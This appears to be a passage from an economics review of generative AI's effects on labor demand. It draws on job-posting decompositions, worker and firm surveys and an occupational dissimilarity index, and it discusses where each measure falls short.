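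### A shift during 2023

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, followed job postings quarter by quarter, so they could date the change more precisely. They drew 9.4 million postings from Lightcast's data for January 2021 to June 2025, then used language models to list the tasks in each posting and classify them by whether AI could speed them up substantially. Each posting gets its own exposure score, so the score for accountants can change as employers rewrite accountants' postings.

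Average exposure can then fall because firms advertise fewer exposed jobs (reallocation), or because the jobs they advertise contain fewer exposed tasks (redesign). If $w_c$ is the share of postings for job type $c$, $X_c$ is its exposure, and both start from their values in a base period, the change in the average is

$$\Delta \bar{X} = \underbrace{\sum_c \Delta w_c\, X_c}_{\text{reallocation}} + \underbrace{\sum_c w_c\, \Delta X_c}_{\text{redesign}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \Delta w_c\, \Delta X_c}_{\text{interaction}}$$

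Suppose half of job postings are for analysts, with exposure 0.6, and half are for nurses, with exposure 0.2. Average exposure is 0.40. If analysts' share of postings then falls to 40% and their exposure falls to 0.5, the average drops by 0.08. The change in the mix of postings (reallocation) accounts for −0.04, the change in analysts' exposure (redesign) for −0.05, and the interaction between the two for +0.01.

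Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Reallocation and redesign both turned negative around the third quarter of 2023. From then on, reallocation accounted for 52% of the decline, redesign for 39% and their interaction for the rest. Wang and colleagues note that the timing fits the arrival of business tools such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI released in August 2023.

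The changes probably began before the third quarter of 2023. A component that crosses zero in that quarter has usually been falling for some time, and the crossing point depends on the base period, just as event-study estimates depend on the reference quarter. The component peaked in early 2022, when postings for exposed occupations also peaked, so some of the reallocation probably reflects the same early decline.

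The redesign component is harder to explain by interest rates because it kept growing while average exposure recovered, so the recovery must have come from firms shifting their advertising back toward exposed jobs. This roughly fits an early hiring shock that was fading while AI gradually changed what the jobs involved. However, Wang and colleagues have no comparison group, and their calculation only describes how the average moved. Employers may also be listing fewer of the duties they take for granted, without changing the work.

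Senior postings shifted earlier than junior ones, and 71% of the senior shift came from reallocation. That share is consistent with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that the content of senior postings hardly changed. The earlier shift in senior postings fits less well with the idea that AI affected beginners first.

### Skills and experience

If AI does beginners' routine work, employers might ask new staff for more experience or for different skills. There is little evidence on whether this has happened, and it dates any change poorly.

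In *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce. A job postings-driven analysis*, Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026) counted terms in 157,552 job postings from 2018 to 2025. Mentions of skills such as "prompt engineering" and "fine-tuning" rose sharply after 2021, while mentions of routine tasks such as "data entry" fell. Taken literally, this would put the start of the change before ChatGPT's release.

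Popa and colleagues combined a dozen unrelated collections of postings, including European healthcare jobs, humanitarian jobs, an American sample from 2019 and several lists made up only of AI or data jobs. If the AI lists make up a larger share of the recent postings than of the older ones, AI terms will become more common in the combined data even if no employer has changed the wording of its postings.

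Hosseini and Lichtinger measured the years since each worker's first recorded job. The average for junior staff rose in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2020 to early 2025, with no break at ChatGPT's launch. If adopters had suddenly begun to demand much more experience from juniors, the averages should have started to separate. This is a rough check, because new hires are only part of the staff and any gap would open slowly. The clearest dated change is still in Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot, where firms became choosier about experienced engineers after their contract review.

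### New tasks in Danish workplaces

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether chatbots had given them new work. Where employers did not promote chatbots, 12% of users said they had new work. About 5% of users were doing more of the same tasks, and 8% had entirely new ones. In workplaces with active initiatives, about 17% of users had new tasks.

These are shares of users, so the shares of all workers are lower. Where employers had no chatbot initiatives, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, and about 3% of all workers had new tasks from using one. Where employers combined encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 93% had used one. If the 17% applies to these users, about 16% of all workers at these employers had new tasks.

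Roughly four in ten of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy. About a third involved checking AI output or following rules on its use, and a quarter involved fitting the tools into the workplace, such as lawyers writing policies on AI use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had extra work. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% had extra work, mostly watching for and responding to pupils' use of AI.

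Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks. This may help explain why hours and earnings did not change even though the work did.

Workers judged for themselves which tasks were new and what caused them. When Humlum and Vestergaard read the workers' descriptions, they could link between 53% and 91% of the new tasks directly to AI, depending on the occupation. They asked about tasks only in 2024, so we know only that this work began sometime in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

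### What American firms and workers report

Firms gave the earliest dated reports of AI replacing tasks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* that 27% of AI-using firms had replaced some worker tasks with AI in the previous six months. The firms answered between December 2023 and February 2024, so most of the period they described falls in the second half of 2023.

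This is weaker evidence of an early effect of generative AI than it first appears. The technologies firms named most often were marketing automation (28%) and virtual agents (22%), and many such products are older than ChatGPT. Large firms, where most people work, also often didn't know whether replacement had occurred. Weighted by employment, only 15% reported replacement and 37% didn't know.

The same firms overestimated how soon AI would take over tasks. About 34% of those that used AI or planned to use it expected this to happen within six months, but two years later only 10% of a broader group of AI users reported it.

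In the 2025–26 survey, 91% of firms that reported an effect on tasks said AI helped with existing work, alone or alongside other effects, according to Bonney and colleagues. Replacing tasks had become less common among firms using AI, but 29% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced more than a small number, up from 15% two years earlier. AI also replaced other software more often than it changed staffing. About 16% of AI-using firms had replaced software or equipment with AI systems, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs but only some tasks*.

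Workers report more replacement than firms do. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, published in Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* in July 2026, a fifth said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7%. Firms' answers to Census surveys may miss this change because a manager may not know that someone has stopped asking a colleague for a spreadsheet, and the colleague may be busy with other work.

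Usage data also show AI in use across many occupations, but typically for a minority of their tasks. TechInformed reports that Google found activity in 68% of occupations in a sample of Gemini use from April 2026. In the median occupation with any recorded use, only 21% of tasks reached Google's threshold. The sample leaves out much business use, so the true share is probably higher.

### The mix of occupations

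If AI replaced whole jobs on a large scale, people would move between occupations or leave work, and the distribution of workers across occupations would change. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, measures this with a dissimilarity index:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2} \sum_o \left| s_{o,t} - s_{o,0} \right|$$

Here $s_{o,t}$ is occupation $o$'s share of all workers in month $t$, and $s_{o,0}$ is its share in the starting month. The sum is halved because each worker who moves lowers one occupation's share and raises another's. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of workers to 45%, 32% and 23%, the differences add up to 10 points and the index is 5, meaning that 5% of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix.

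The index captures only net moves. If ten accountants become clerks while ten clerks become accountants, it doesn't change.

The Budget Lab's researchers start the index in November 2022 and compare its movement with that after computers and the internet arrived. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, they report that the mix of occupations changed slightly faster over the first 33 months than in the earlier periods. The company blog Stan Ventures puts the difference at about one percentage point, and the total shift in the internet's first six years, 1996 to 2002, at about 7 points. In June 2026, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported that the index was still moving much as it had after earlier technologies.

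The faster change had begun before ChatGPT's launch, so the researchers doubt that AI is the main cause. They also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady.

AI could still have a large effect on the mix of occupations, although the mix has so far changed at a similar pace to that seen with earlier technologies. Computers changed it a great deal, but over decades. A similar pace of change after three years rules out a sudden collapse but not a slow transformation. The comparison also depends on the month chosen as the start of the computer or internet era, which is harder to pin down than ChatGPT's release.

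### What the index can miss

A job loss concentrated among beginners would barely change the index. By June 2026, the shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs in the ADP payroll records was roughly 0.8% of all employment. Even if the same shortfall had occurred nationwide and every missing worker had moved to an unexposed occupation, the index would have risen by at most 0.8 points, which is close to the one-point difference between this period and the earlier ones. The index is therefore equally consistent with the whole payroll gap being real and with AI having caused none of it.

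It also can't show change within an occupation, which Friedman, who writes a personal newsletter, considers its main flaw. A translator who now spends the day correcting a chatbot's drafts is still counted as a translator. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that studies of existing occupations can also miss new kinds of work. Earlier technologies were followed by new occupations that added to employment.

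Sampling error also pushes the index up. The Budget Lab uses the Current Population Survey, in which chance makes some occupations look slightly too large and others too small, and the absolute values in the formula stop these errors from cancelling. If there were 500 occupations of equal size and nobody ever changed jobs, two separate samples of 50,000 people, roughly the survey's size, would still give an index of about 5.6 points. Averaging each end over twelve months would cut this to about 1.6 if every month's sample were new, but the survey interviews many of the same households repeatedly, so the reduction would be smaller. A smaller sample or a longer list of occupations would therefore make the mix appear to change more in one decade than in another, and a small difference in either could shift the index by one point.
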